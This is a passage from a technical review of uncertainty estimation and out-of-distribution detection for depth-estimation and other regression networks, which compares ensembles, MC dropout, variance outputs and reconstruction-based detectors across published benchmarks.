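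*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) combines such weights with a training penalty that also addresses changes in the relation between input and answer. According to the paper, methods designed for the worst possible shift produce excessively large intervals. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new calibration set for each domain, such as each clinic. This is probably the most dependable remedy where it is feasible, but it cannot help the first time an unfamiliar object, such as a harp, appears.

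*SteelAgent* proposes monitoring coverage once measured outcomes arrive and investigating if it drops. A car with a laser scanner could monitor coverage continuously by checking how many laser distances fall inside the depth network's intervals, but a system with only a camera would have no such measurements.

### False alarms when bad inputs are rare

Suppose a camera records 100,000 frames, of which 100 are OOD. A detector catches 75% of the OOD frames and raises false alarms on 5% of the others:

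| | OOD frames | Familiar frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 4,995 | 5,070 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 94,905 | 94,930 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 1.5% of the flags are right. At ten frames per second, a flag comes every two seconds on average, so a person asked to check each one would soon stop paying attention. For half of the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.075%.

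Benchmarks don't show this problem because OOD images make up so much of their test sets. Hornauer and colleagues deliberately used fewer OOD images than familiar ones, but their test set still had 300 OOD images and 654 familiar images from NYU Depth V2. In that mixture, 87% of the same detector's flags would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 are the same for both mixtures because they are based on rates calculated separately for OOD and familiar images. The share of correct flags depends on how rare OOD images are, which a team has to estimate for its own system.

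Whether such a detector is useful depends on the response to its flags. Acting on all 5,070 flags is justified only if the benefit of preventing one failure outweighs the burden of 68 needless responses. That may be true if the response is to slow down briefly or consult a second sensor, but hardly if it is to wake an operator.

Requiring a second check to agree can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both checks would flag about 56 OOD frames and 250 familiar ones, so 18% of the frames flagged twice would be OOD. But two scores from the same network are unlikely to be independent. Requiring several consecutive flags also helps less than it seems to, because consecutive frames look alike.

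### A global map filtered by its uncertainty

The tree-height map uses such a filter. Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2023) estimated the height of vegetation over the world's land surface in 2020, with one value every 10 m, or about 1.3 trillion pixels. They used images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and training heights from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that samples at most 4% of the land.

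They trained five convolutional networks with the Gaussian NLL, as in a deep ensemble. For each place, they processed images from ten dates, picking one of the five networks at random for each image. They averaged the predicted heights, giving more weight to predictions with low variance, and computed the uncertainty of the result with a weighted version of the total variance formula. This gave them some of the benefit of an ensemble with no more computation than running a single network on every image.

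On regions held out from training, discarding the 20% most uncertain estimates lowered the RMSE from 6.0 to 5.2 m and the average overestimate from 1.3 to 1.0 m, but it left gaps in the map. Because uncertainty grows with height, a single threshold would remove mostly tall forest, which stores the most carbon. Lang and colleagues therefore also tested a threshold that adapts to the predicted height, which preserves the full range of heights. They found that calibration varied between vegetation types and advise users to recalibrate for their own region.

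Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, later checked the map against about 49,000 GEDI measurements. Its 90% intervals were 12.8 m wide on average but contained only 64% of the measured heights, and its 50% intervals contained 37%. The map's uncertainty is closer to estimate A than to estimate B. Filtering by it improves the map, but its error bars are too small. No single scaling factor would fully correct them, because the widths of the 50% intervals would need to be multiplied by about 1.45, and those of intervals meant to contain 64% of heights by about 1.8.

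Schrödter and colleagues added quantile outputs to a newer network. Its 90% intervals were about half as wide, at 6.5 m, and contained 88% of the measurements. But for trees taller than 30 m, the 95% quantile output, which should exceed 95% of measured heights, exceeded fewer than 70% of them. When they grouped the pixels by predicted height instead of measured height, calibration was good throughout. This shortfall is hard to correct because a user of the map knows only the predicted height and cannot identify the tall trees whose height the network underestimated.

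## How well uncertainty marks errors on familiar inputs

Several groups have added competing uncertainty methods to the same depth network and measured how well each identifies the network's errors. Most of these tests use training and test images from the same dataset.

### Five methods on one foundation model

Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to predict distances in metres and tested it with five uncertainty methods: a Gaussian variance output, MC dropout, a sub-ensemble, test-time augmentation and learned confidence. The sub-ensemble has ten decoders on one shared encoder, and each training batch updates only one decoder. Test-time augmentation compares the depth maps for the original image, its mirror image and an upside-down copy. Learned confidence adds an output C for each pixel and minimizes C·L − 0.2 log C, where L is the depth loss. The minimum is at C = 0.2/L,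 so confidence should be low where the loss is high.

They trained small, base and large versions on four datasets: NYU Depth V2, Cityscapes (street scenes), UseGeo (aerial photographs) and HOPE (household objects). HOPE's test images are less familiar than those in the other datasets because they are real, while its training images are synthetic.

A pixel counts as inaccurate if its predicted and true depths differ by a factor of 1.25 or more. Each method flags the pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image. This flags half the pixels, so random flags would catch 50% of the inaccurate ones. The table shows the percentage of inaccurate pixels that each method caught.

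| Method | NYU, large model | NYU, small | Cityscapes, small | Aerial, small | HOPE, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 91.2 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 23.7 | 57.5 |
| MC dropout | 79.8 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 67.2 | 56.2 |
| Sub-ensemble | 73.4 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 46.7 | 52.8 |
| Test-time augmentation | 59.8 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 64.7 | 56.4 |
| Learned confidence | 26.8 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 47.6 |

The variance output did best everywhere except on the aerial images. Its catch rate did not always improve with a larger model. On Cityscapes, it fell from 70.6% with the small model to 62.0% with the large one.

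Learned confidence did much worse than chance on NYU. With the large model, the unflagged half of each image contained about 73% of the bad pixels. A reversed sign could explain this, because Landgraf and colleagues write that they interpret the confidences as uncertainties, although a high C means a low loss. But a reversed sign wouldn't explain the 61.9% on Cityscapes.

The 91.2% is probably an average of the rates for individual images, which gives an image with ten inaccurate pixels as much weight as one with ten thousand. The other published figures allow a rough calculation over all pixels. With the large model and the variance output, 4.1% of NYU pixels were inaccurate. In the unflagged half, 2.0% were inaccurate, which is 1.0% of all pixels. The flags therefore caught about 76% of the inaccurate pixels. The same calculation gives about 70% for MC dropout, so the variance output still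 leads, but by less.

The Cityscapes figures are harder to interpret. With learned confidence, 73.3% of all pixels were accurate but only 65.8% of the unflagged ones, even though the flags reportedly caught more than half of the errors. The figures for all five methods are consistent if about a quarter of the pixels were counted as inaccurate regardless of the prediction, perhaps because they had no reference depth. If so, the share of errors caught partly reflects how uncertain each method was about unlabelled areas such as the sky. The HOPE figures have a similar mismatch.

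### The failure on aerial images

Landgraf and colleagues attribute the variance output's 23.7% to the large distances in aerial images. Larger distances lead to larger errors and variances, which raise the loss, and the loss's logarithmic term penalizes high variances. The researchers did not adjust any training settings to compensate.

The logarithmic term alone is an unlikely cause, because measuring depth in units a tenth as large adds the same constant, 2.3, to the loss at every pixel and doesn't change which relative variances are best. The start of training is a more plausible cause. If the network begins with a standard deviation near 1 m and errors of tens of metres, the squared-residual term is very large. Dividing all depths by a constant before training would test this. However, the variance output did well on Cityscapes, which also contains large distances.

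The difference between methods on the aerial images may also be smaller than the published figures suggest. Only about 2% of the pixels were inaccurate. Calculated over all pixels, the small model's catch rate is roughly 43% for the variance output and 50% for MC dropout. Rounding affects these rates because there are so few errors, and neither is clearly different from chance. The published 67.2% for MC dropout may come mostly from images with very few inaccurate pixels.

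### Effects on depth accuracy

An uncertainty method can also change the depth map itself. The next table gives the small model's RMSE in metres.

| Method | NYU | Cityscapes | Aerial | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty method | 0.340 | 7.14 | 7.37 | 0.263 |
| Variance output | 0.342 | 7.74 | 7.47 | 0.277 |
| MC dropout | 0.422 | 8.53 | 6.68 | 0.274 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.340 | 7.71 | 7.26 | 0.262 |
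| Test-time augmentation | 0.399 | 6.47 | 7.08 | 0.264 |
| Learned confidence | 0.343 | 7.49 | 8.21 | 0.259 |

MC dropout raised the RMSE by 24% on NYU and 19% on Cityscapes, where the share of accurate pixels fell from 70.4% to 41.7%. It improved accuracy on the aerial images with the small model but not with the base or large one. (For NYU and Cityscapes, the published accuracy figures for MC dropout are identical for the base and large models, which looks like a copying error, so the small model is the safer guide.)

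Test-time augmentation made depth predictions worse on NYU but improved them on the aerial images with all three model sizes. The upside-down copy of each image probably explains both results, because a room looks wrong upside down, while an aerial photograph has no natural top.

Because of these accuracy changes, the catch rates are measured on different sets of errors. On NYU, 13.3% of the small model's pixels were inaccurate with MC dropout, compared with 7.6% with the variance output. Of the pixels left unflagged, 90.0% were accurate with MC dropout and 95.3% with the variance output. A robot that used only the unflagged depths would be better off with the variance output, which also adds almost no running time.

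Landgraf and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian loss is the most promising option. The results support this for indoor scenes, but they come from one threshold that discards half of every image. They don't show how many errors a system would catch if it could discard only 5%.

### Ensembles compared with dropout

Landgraf and colleagues did not test full ensembles, but Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared them with MC dropout in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. The task was depth completion, where the network receives a photograph and laser distances for about 4% of its pixels and predicts the distances for the rest. All networks also predicted a Gaussian variance. The training images came from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated version of KITTI, and the test images from the real KITTI, so this was not purely a test on familiar inputs.

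The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) measures how far the ranking of errors by uncertainty falls short of the best possible ranking, so lower is better. Ensembles had a lower AUSE than MC dropout throughout, and both improved at a similar rate as the number of networks or passes rose to 32. Calibration improved as the ensemble grew but steadily worsened with more dropout passes. Because a single pass has no model variance and relies only on the variance output, this means that adding dropout passes gave worse error bars than using the variance output alone.

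The dropout networks used a rate of 50% in seven blocks near the middle. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap on a particular task. Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth*, tested where dropout works best. Their networks also predicted a variance. They trained and tested on the same kind of images, either SceneNet's synthetic indoor scenes or NYU Depth V2.

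| Method | SceneNet RMSE | SceneNet AUSE | NYU RMSE | NYU AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.653 m | 0.084 | 0.584 m | 0.159 |
| 30% dropout throughout the encoder | 0.640 m | 0.099 | 0.618 m | 0.165 |
| 30% dropout throughout the decoder | 0.678 m | 0.127 | 0.631 m | 0.177 |

The ensemble ranked errors best on both datasets, and encoder dropout at this rate came closer to it than decoder dropout did. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues suggest that decoder dropout does worse because it leaves out uncertainty about the encoder's features. At a rate of 50%, however, the two placements had almost the same AUSE on NYU.

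Uncertainties that ranked errors well were still poorly calibrated. On SceneNet, the area between the stated and observed confidence levels was 0.48 for the ensemble, close to the maximum of 0.5. Because the networks were overconfident, this means their intervals contained the true depth at under 2% of pixels, averaged over all confidence levels. The ranking was still useful for aligning two views of a room to find how far the camera had moved. Removing the 5% most uncertain points reduced the error in the camera's position from 0.190 to 0.179 m, but removing 70% raised it to 0.238 m because too few points remained.

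### Networks trained without depth labels

Laser-measured depths are expensive, so many depth networks for driving learn by self-supervision. The network predicts a depth map for one image, the training program uses it to reconstruct that image from another view of the scene, and the loss measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original. The other view can come from a stereo camera, whose geometry is known, or from another frame of a video. With video, a second network has to estimate the camera's movement, and the overall scale of the scene remains unknown.

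In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) compared 11 uncertainty strategies for Monodepth2, a self-supervised convolutional network, on KITTI. They applied the heteroscedastic loss to the reconstruction error because there was no depth error to use. They also proposed self-teaching, which trains an ordinary self-supervised network and then trains a second copy to predict both the first network's depths and a variance. The table gives the AUSE for RMSE with each kind of training.

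| Method | Video | Stereo | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 2.57 | 6.16 | 7.11 |
| Ensemble | 3.98 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| Variance output | 2.56 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| Self-teaching | 2.01 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Ensemble with variance output | 2.45 | 0.81 | 1.96 |
| Ensemble with self-teaching | 1.92 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

With video training, the ensemble ranked errors worse than random. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale. If two networks predict the same shape for a street but at different scales, their outputs will differ at every pixel, and most at the distant ones, even where the shape is right.

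The variance output has a related problem with video, because a poor reconstruction can result from a wrong depth or a wrong estimate of the camera's movement, and the predicted variance covers both. Stereo training removes the uncertainty about movement, and the variance output then ranked errors much better than self-teaching did. Self-teaching avoids the problem with video because it compares the second network's depths directly with the first's. However, its variance reflects only differences between the two, so it can be low where the second network has learned to copy an error exactly.

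MC dropout reduced accuracy with every kind of training. When training combined video and stereo, it raised the RMSE from 3.74 to 5.89 m, and its uncertainty ranked errors worse than a random ordering would. Poggi and colleagues placed dropout only in the decoder, so these results may reflect that placement more than MC dropout in general.

### Gradients as an uncertainty score

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, propose a method for networks that are already trained. It has four steps:

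1. Predict depth for the image and its mirror image, and flip the second depth map back.
2. Calculate the squared difference between the two maps. If the network has a variance output, add twice the square of that output.
3. Use backpropagation to find how sensitive this quantity is to each feature in a layer of the decoder, without changing any weights.
4. At each position, take the largest gradient across the channels, enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

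The method can also combine several layers by taking the highest score at each pixel. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which took 19 ms with Monodepth2, while eight dropout passes took 47 ms.

On Monodepth2 trained with video, the gradients had an AUSE for RMSE of 0.53, where lower is better. The difference between the original and mirrored predictions scored 2.87, so the gradients added information beyond that difference. The variance output scored 2.56 and self-teaching 2.01.

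The advantage of gradients over self-teaching depends heavily on the measure of error. For relative error, the AUSE was nearly the same, at 0.029 with gradients and 0.030 with self-teaching. The RMSE depends more on distant pixels, so the gradients may mainly have been better at assigning high uncertainty to those. Using the predicted distance itself as an uncertainty score would help check this, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

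With depth labels, the advantage largely disappears. On NYU Depth V2, the AUSE for RMSE was 0.160 for a trained variance output, 0.173 for an ensemble and 0.252 for gradients from an ordinary network. Gradients from the network with a variance output scored 0.177, but did slightly better than the variance output for relative error (0.054 against 0.056).

The method rescales each uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1, so every image has a pixel with a score of 1, however good its depth map is. The scores can rank pixels within an image, but they cannot show that one image is less reliable than another or give an error in metres.

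### Rankings that carry over and rankings that reverse

When networks have depth labels, a predicted variance usually ranks errors better than MC dropout alone, except on the aerial images. Landgraf and colleagues found this on NYU, Cityscapes and HOPE, and Hornauer and colleagues found it on NYU. Full ensembles also beat MC dropout in the labelled tests of Gustafsson, Rodríguez-Puigvert and Hornauer. Sub-ensembles do not reliably beat it. On NYU, MC dropout caught more errors than Landgraf's sub-ensemble with the base and large models, perhaps because sharing one encoder makes the sub-ensemble's predictions too similar.

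In self-supervised networks, neither ensembles nor MC dropout is consistently better at marking errors, even when stereo training provides known camera geometry. With stereo training, Hornauer's group found an AUSE for RMSE (lower is better) of 2.29 for an ensemble of Monodepth2 networks and 6.32 for MC dropout. On MonoViT, which has a transformer encoder, the AUSE was 3.48 for the ensemble and 2.04 for MC dropout.

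MC dropout often reduces accuracy, but not always. Encoder dropout gave the lowest RMSE on SceneNet, and Kendall and Gal's dropout network was slightly more accurate than their plain one on Make3D. A team choosing a method should therefore test it on its own network, with dropout in more than one place, and check the depth map as well as the uncertainty map.

### The size of the uncertainty

Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, measured whether predicted uncertainties are the right size. They divided each pixel's absolute error by its predicted standard deviation, took the median, and divided that by 0.6745, the median expected for a calibrated Gaussian. A result of 1 means the uncertainties are the right size on average, and a result of 2 means they are half as large as they should be.

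All 17 uncertainty estimates tested on KITTI were the wrong size, including those from systems trained with depth labels. The ratios ranged from about 0.6 to 6. MonoProb, a self-supervised network that outputs its uncertainty in metres, had a ratio of 1.94 overall and more than 3 in the nearest distance range, where a car has the least time to react.

Kim and Huang correct the overall size of the predicted uncertainties with a single scaling factor, which they estimate without a laser scanner. They calculate depths from stereo pairs with a conventional matching algorithm and use the differences between these depths and the network's in place of the true errors. On KITTI, this factor was within 8% of the one based on laser distances for 16 of the 17 estimates. The factor was less accurate on two other driving datasets, probably because the stereo matching made more mistakes there.

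Scaling cannot correct how the uncertainty varies across pixels. When MonoProb's predicted uncertainty rose tenfold, the actual error rose only 5.5-fold. Kim and Huang therefore retrained the network to make its uncertainty match its disagreement with MonoViT, then applied the scaling factor. The ratio for the nearest distances fell to 0.96, and the AUSE for relative error improved from 0.034 to 0.025. The new uncertainty still does not specifically flag places where both networks make the same mistake.

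## Whether uncertainty reveals out-of-distribution inputs

A network's uncertainty may rank errors well on images of rooms like those it was trained on, yet fail to rise on a photograph of a harbour. People usually expect it to rise because networks that agree on familiar images should disagree on new ones.

### The argument from disagreement

The argument has four premises:

1. Many different networks fit the training data about equally well.
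2. On inputs like the training data, these networks make nearly the same predictions, because the data rule out the others.
3. On other inputs, the data rule out much less, so the predictions differ.
4. The few networks that a method samples vary as much as the plausible networks do.

If all four premises hold, strong disagreement marks an unfamiliar input and close agreement marks a familiar one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) defends the first premise by noting that networks trained from different random starts often reach different solutions. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) states the third in terms of hypotheses, several of which can be optimal on the training distribution and still give different answers outside it.

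Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the argument with a "diagonal" dataset, in which two cues always go together. Suppose that in every training image, an object's apparent size and its position on the floor indicate the same distance. One network may rely on size and another on position, and both will be accurate. The networks will disagree about a doll's house, because its size and position indicate different distances.

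A model with two weights shows how each method handles conflicting cues. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two cues. All 100 training examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1, and their labels have mean 1 and noise variance 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The data determine the sum of the weights fairly precisely but contain no information about their difference. The table gives the model variance for a familiar input and for one with conflicting cues.

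| Method | Cues agree (1, 1) | Cues conflict (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 2 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MC dropout on the cues, 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

The independent Gaussians fail because they can't represent two weights whose sum is known but whose difference is unknown. They must be narrow in every direction to fit the data, so the approximate posterior gives far too little uncertainty when the cues conflict. Dropout fails because its variance depends only on the squares of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which stay the same when x₂ changes sign.

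The ensemble does better without weight decay because gradient descent then leaves the difference between each member's weights at its starting value. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves more generally that, for linear models, the ensemble's variance is the exact posterior variance times a constant that depends on the scale of the starting weights. The variance can be wrong by any factor, but it still ranks inputs correctly, which is enough for flagging. If the training objective has a single best solution, as it does with weight decay here, every member reaches it and the disagreement disappears. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these cases.

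### How networks can agree on something new

The fourth premise fails when the sampled networks are too alike. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) stresses the importance of how much the networks differ as functions, which different weights don't guarantee. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members of an ensemble made very similar predictions despite their independent initializations. Their predictions remained similar when a shift in the inputs raised their errors, and the ensemble's likelihood score was then less than 3% better than a single network's. These networks process graphs rather than images, and their epistemic variance was much smaller than their aleatoric variance, whereas in Kendall and Gal's depth experiments the epistemic variance was more than five times the aleatoric variance.

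An encoder can also give an unfamiliar object, such as a harp, nearly the same features as a familiar one, such as a chair. Training a network only to predict distance does little to preserve the details that distinguish the two, and without those details even an exact posterior over the later layers would give low uncertainty for the harp. Separately trained encoders may help, unless they all discard the same details.

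The third premise can fail too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting OOD inputs as the training set grows, because the posterior contracts. For example, suppose a model has one weight, all training inputs are x = 1, and the noise variance is 1. After N examples, the model variance at x = 10 is about 100/N. It falls from 1 after 100 examples to 0.01 after 10,000, although x = 10 is still just as far from the training data.

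The two-cue model differs because no number of examples with matching cues would determine the difference between its weights. The answer to the dispute therefore depends on whether the training data determine the function everywhere or only where there are data. For a flexible depth network, the second is more plausible, at least for some inputs.

The 2025 paper raises a more basic objection, which using more flexible networks does not resolve. A classifier's epistemic uncertainty is about the label, not about whether the input is unfamiliar. Similarly, epistemic uncertainty in depth estimation is about the depth. If every plausible network locates the harp by the point where it touches the floor, the networks will agree on its distance, and they may all be right. If they are, a detector of wrong depths should not flag the harp, even though a detector of unfamiliar objects should.

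### Indoor networks given street scenes

In the best-known favourable test, Amini and colleagues gave depth networks trained on indoor scenes driving scenes from ApolloScape. They averaged the entropy of the predictions over each image and compared the distribution of these averages with that for unseen indoor images. The evidential network's entropy was clearly higher on the driving scenes, and the increase was about as large as for MC dropout and the ensemble.

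Two later studies used the same pair of datasets and found less support for evidential regression. Nair and colleagues found that only the Laplace network statistically separated indoor from street images, and that the evidential network separated them least. They trained the networks on labels with simulated sensor faults, which might explain the difference. Faulty labels can raise the uncertainty on indoor images, bringing it closer to the uncertainty on street images.

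But Baumann and colleagues trained without added label faults and also found only a modest separation for evidential regression, while uncertainty rose markedly for their MIMO network and their ensemble, so faulty labels are not the whole explanation. The studies also differed in learning rate, length of training and implementation of the loss. Any of these could matter, since Meinert found that longer training improved the separation even for a plain variance output.

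*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) adds a separate uncertainty estimator to an already trained depth network. It tests the estimator on ApolloScape and on mirrored NYU images, which differ much less from the training data. On the mirrored images, the estimator and a similar earlier method both underestimated the depth network's errors. Both methods improved on both datasets when trained on more varied images, because the training then covered more of the depth network's possible errors and left less to extrapolate.

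Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, try to build sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs into the variance itself. Their method has three training steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with a mean and a variance output.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a probability density to the features of the training images.
3. Divide the predicted variance by the density of the input's features, and retrain the output layer with this change.

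Rare features have a low density, so they produce a large variance. Bui and Liu prove that the variance grows without limit as the features move away from those of the training images. The proof concerns distance between features, not images, so a harp with the same features as a chair in the training set would still get a low variance. By the same theorem, the variance approaches zero as the density grows without limit. A variance near zero would be wrong at the chair's outline, where the depth stays ambiguous however many similar patches the training set contains.

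Their depth experiment allows a direct comparison of predicted and actual errors. The predicted error here is the square root of the average predicted variance, and all values are in the networks' output units.

| Method | NYU: actual RMSE | NYU: predicted error | ApolloScape: actual RMSE | ApolloScape: predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.358 | 0.086 |
| MC dropout | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.105 |
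| Evidential regression | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.539 | 0.135 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.344 | 0.132 |
| Density-Regression | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.360 | 0.136 |

Every method's predicted uncertainty rose on the ApolloScape street scenes, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.6. Actual errors rose by a factor of 7 to 15, which made them 2.6 to 4.2 times as large as predicted. A threshold on uncertainty could therefore flag many of these images, but the uncertainty is far too small for a car to use as an error bar. Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error on the street scenes, at 20.7 against 22.6 for the ensemble, but both values are far higher than the 0.08 and 0.09 on indoor images.

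All these tests are easy. Rooms and streets differ so much in colour, lighting, layout and scale that almost any score that depends on the image might separate them. Kendall and Gal reversed the direction, training on outdoor images and testing on indoor ones, but their test had the same weakness.

### Eight tests with mixed results

Hornauer and colleagues used more networks and more kinds of unfamiliar image in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They trained Monodepth2 and Pixelformer, a transformer-based network, on NYU Depth V2 with measured depths. The unfamiliar images were outdoor photographs from Places365, of scenes such as cliffs, harbours and highways.

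They also trained Monodepth2 and MonoViT on KITTI by self-supervision from video. They tested these networks on indoor photographs from Places365, street scenes from India, and computer-generated streets from Virtual KITTI. Each test combined 300 out-of-distribution images with about 650 in-distribution ones, and each image's score was its average uncertainty over all pixels.

The comparison covered four uncertainty methods: the difference between the depth maps for an image and its mirror image, a variance output, MC dropout at 20% in the decoder, and BayesCap, a second network that learns a distribution around the output of an already trained depth network.

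Hornauer's group added a detector that doesn't use depth uncertainty. They froze the depth network's encoder and trained a new decoder, on familiar images only, to reproduce the original photograph from the encoder's features. The decoder should reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so the score is its reproduction error, taken from the worst colour channel at each pixel and averaged over the image.

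The next table gives the AUROC in per cent. The number in brackets is the percentage of unfamiliar images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones. It equals 100 minus the FPR95. Random flagging would score 50 (5).

| Training data, network | Unfamiliar images | Mirror difference | Variance output | BayesCap | MC dropout | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, Monodepth2 | Outdoor Places | 56.4 (12) | 77.3 (32) | 35.0 (10) | 49.5 (9) | 74.8 (35) |
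| NYU, Pixelformer | Outdoor Places | 79.1 (32) | 40.7 (3) | 39.7 (3) | 88.1 (54) | 93.2 (78) |
| KITTI, Monodepth2 | Indoor Places | 97.4 (88) | 34.0 (3) | 71.7 (30) | 25.5 (0) | 99.4 (97) |
| KITTI, Monodepth2 | India | 59.6 (6) | 41.1 (9) | 40.9 (1) | 53.4 (7) | 89.3 (75) |
| KITTI, Monodepth2 | Virtual KITTI | 76.0 (18) | 26.0 (1) | 47.9 (4) | 36.5 (2) | 99.4 (98) |
| KITTI, MonoViT | Indoor Places | 94.2 (65) | 22.5 (3) | 52.3 (0) | 68.7 (14) | 99.7 (99) |
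| KITTI, MonoViT | India | 46.5 (0) | 35.3 (2) | 51.1 (0) | 64.2 (17) | 96.0 (85) |
| KITTI, MonoViT | Virtual KITTI | 68.0 (4) | 25.4 (1) | 56.1 (0) | 51.4 (8) | 97.5 (91) |

MC dropout's AUROC ranged from 25.5% to 88.1%. At its worst, it flagged only one of the 300 indoor photographs, even though they should differ greatly from the German street scenes used to train the network. At its best, it still missed nearly half of the out-of-distribution images. The variance output's AUROC ranged from 22.5% to 77.3% and was better than chance in only one of the eight tests.

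The Indian streets were hard for every method, including reconstruction. They are probably the most realistic test, since a driving system is more likely to receive images from a new country than images of a bathroom.

Hornauer and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is unsuitable for detecting OOD inputs in tasks like depth estimation. That conclusion is too broad given the Pixelformer result. They also tested dropout only in the decoder, where it ranked errors poorly in other studies as well. The results do show that a method that works for one network and one kind of unfamiliar image may not work for another.

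### What the reconstruction score measures

Reconstruction was the best method in seven of the eight tests by AUROC, and in all eight by the share of unfamiliar images detected. Its success depends on the frozen depth features. When Hornauer's group instead trained an encoder and decoder from scratch to reproduce the KITTI images, the average AUROC was only 52.2% with Monodepth2's design and 35.0% with MonoViT's. That version also reproduced unfamiliar images well, so its reconstruction errors did not reliably identify them.

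Training the depth network and image decoder together gave average AUROCs of 98.6% and 94.2%, similar to the 96.0% and 97.7% with a frozen encoder. But joint training raised the depth RMSE from 3.94 to 4.26 for Monodepth2 and from 3.47 to 3.70 for MonoViT. Freezing the encoder leaves the depth map unchanged.

The reproductions of unfamiliar images had the right outlines but the wrong colours. The detector may therefore respond largely to colour schemes, which would be consistent with the artificial colours of Virtual KITTI and the interiors of Places365. If so, a harp in the browns of an ordinary living room might go undetected, and a camera with a different white balance might cause false alarms in familiar rooms. The harp would also cover few pixels, so even a bad reproduction of it would barely change an average over the image.

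### Why a score can fall below chance

An AUROC of 25.5% means that a random KITTI image had a higher dropout variance than a random indoor photograph about three times out of four. The variance therefore carried information about which dataset an image came from, and the networks were systematically more certain on the unfamiliar images. Hornauer and colleagues do not test why, but there are several possible explanations.

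Uncertainty may scale with predicted depth. If a network's standard deviation is always about 10% of the predicted depth, it averages 2 m for a street with an average predicted depth of 20 m, but only 0.3 m for a room with an average predicted depth of 3 m. The room's prediction then appears almost seven times as certain only because its predicted depth is smaller.

This explanation depends on the units. Monodepth2 normally outputs inverse depth, in which near surfaces have large values. A constant relative error would then make the room look less certain than the street, the opposite of what happened. Distance also can't easily explain the variance output's 26.0% on Virtual KITTI, whose streets imitate those of KITTI.

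A second possible explanation is that the KITTI networks were trained without depth labels, so their variance outputs describe image-matching error, which can differ a lot from depth error. On a blank wall, a wrong depth still gives a good match because shifting a uniform patch changes nothing. The networks could therefore predict low variance in rooms with plain walls and computer-generated streets with smooth surfaces, even where the depths are wrong.

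All six variance results for the KITTI networks were below chance, which fits this explanation. Hornauer and colleagues likewise attribute the variance output's good result with Monodepth2 on NYU to training on real depth errors. But Pixelformer also had measured depths, and its variance output scored 40.7%, so depth labels are evidently not enough for a good result.

Dropout may also give low uncertainty on an unfamiliar image if the image activates few of the features that the network learned. Masking a unit adds little variance when the unit's output is small, so the passes may agree for that reason alone.

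The below-chance scores will remain unexplained until someone separates these causes, which some simple experiments could do. One could score each image by its average predicted depth alone, divide the uncertainty by the predicted depth, or compare images with the same amount of texture.

Reversing the score does not solve the problem, because uncertainty on unfamiliar images can be either lower or higher than usual. With Monodepth2 on KITTI, dropout variance was lower than usual for indoor photographs and slightly higher for Indian streets. A team would need examples of the unfamiliar images to know which way to set the threshold. A rule that flags both unusually low and unusually high uncertainty would avoid this need. Guarino's method, which flags improbable combinations of scores, could work this way.

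### Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs

Detecting an unfamiliar image is useful for safety only if the network's output on it is likely to be wrong. Hornauer and colleagues checked this for Virtual KITTI, where Monodepth2's relative error was 0.305, compared with 0.090 on KITTI. The share of pixels with a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth fell from 91.4% to 51.1%. A warning is clearly justified here, but flagging the whole image would also discard the roughly half of its pixels that were acceptable by that standard. They report no such figures for the Indian streets, so it is unclear how many of the flags there would have been justified.

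*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) measured how rejecting unfamiliar images affects a system's errors. The networks predict one number per image, such as the volume of a heart chamber, so this is not dense regression. The researchers adjusted each method's 90% intervals on validation images, then tested them on images from a different source or range.

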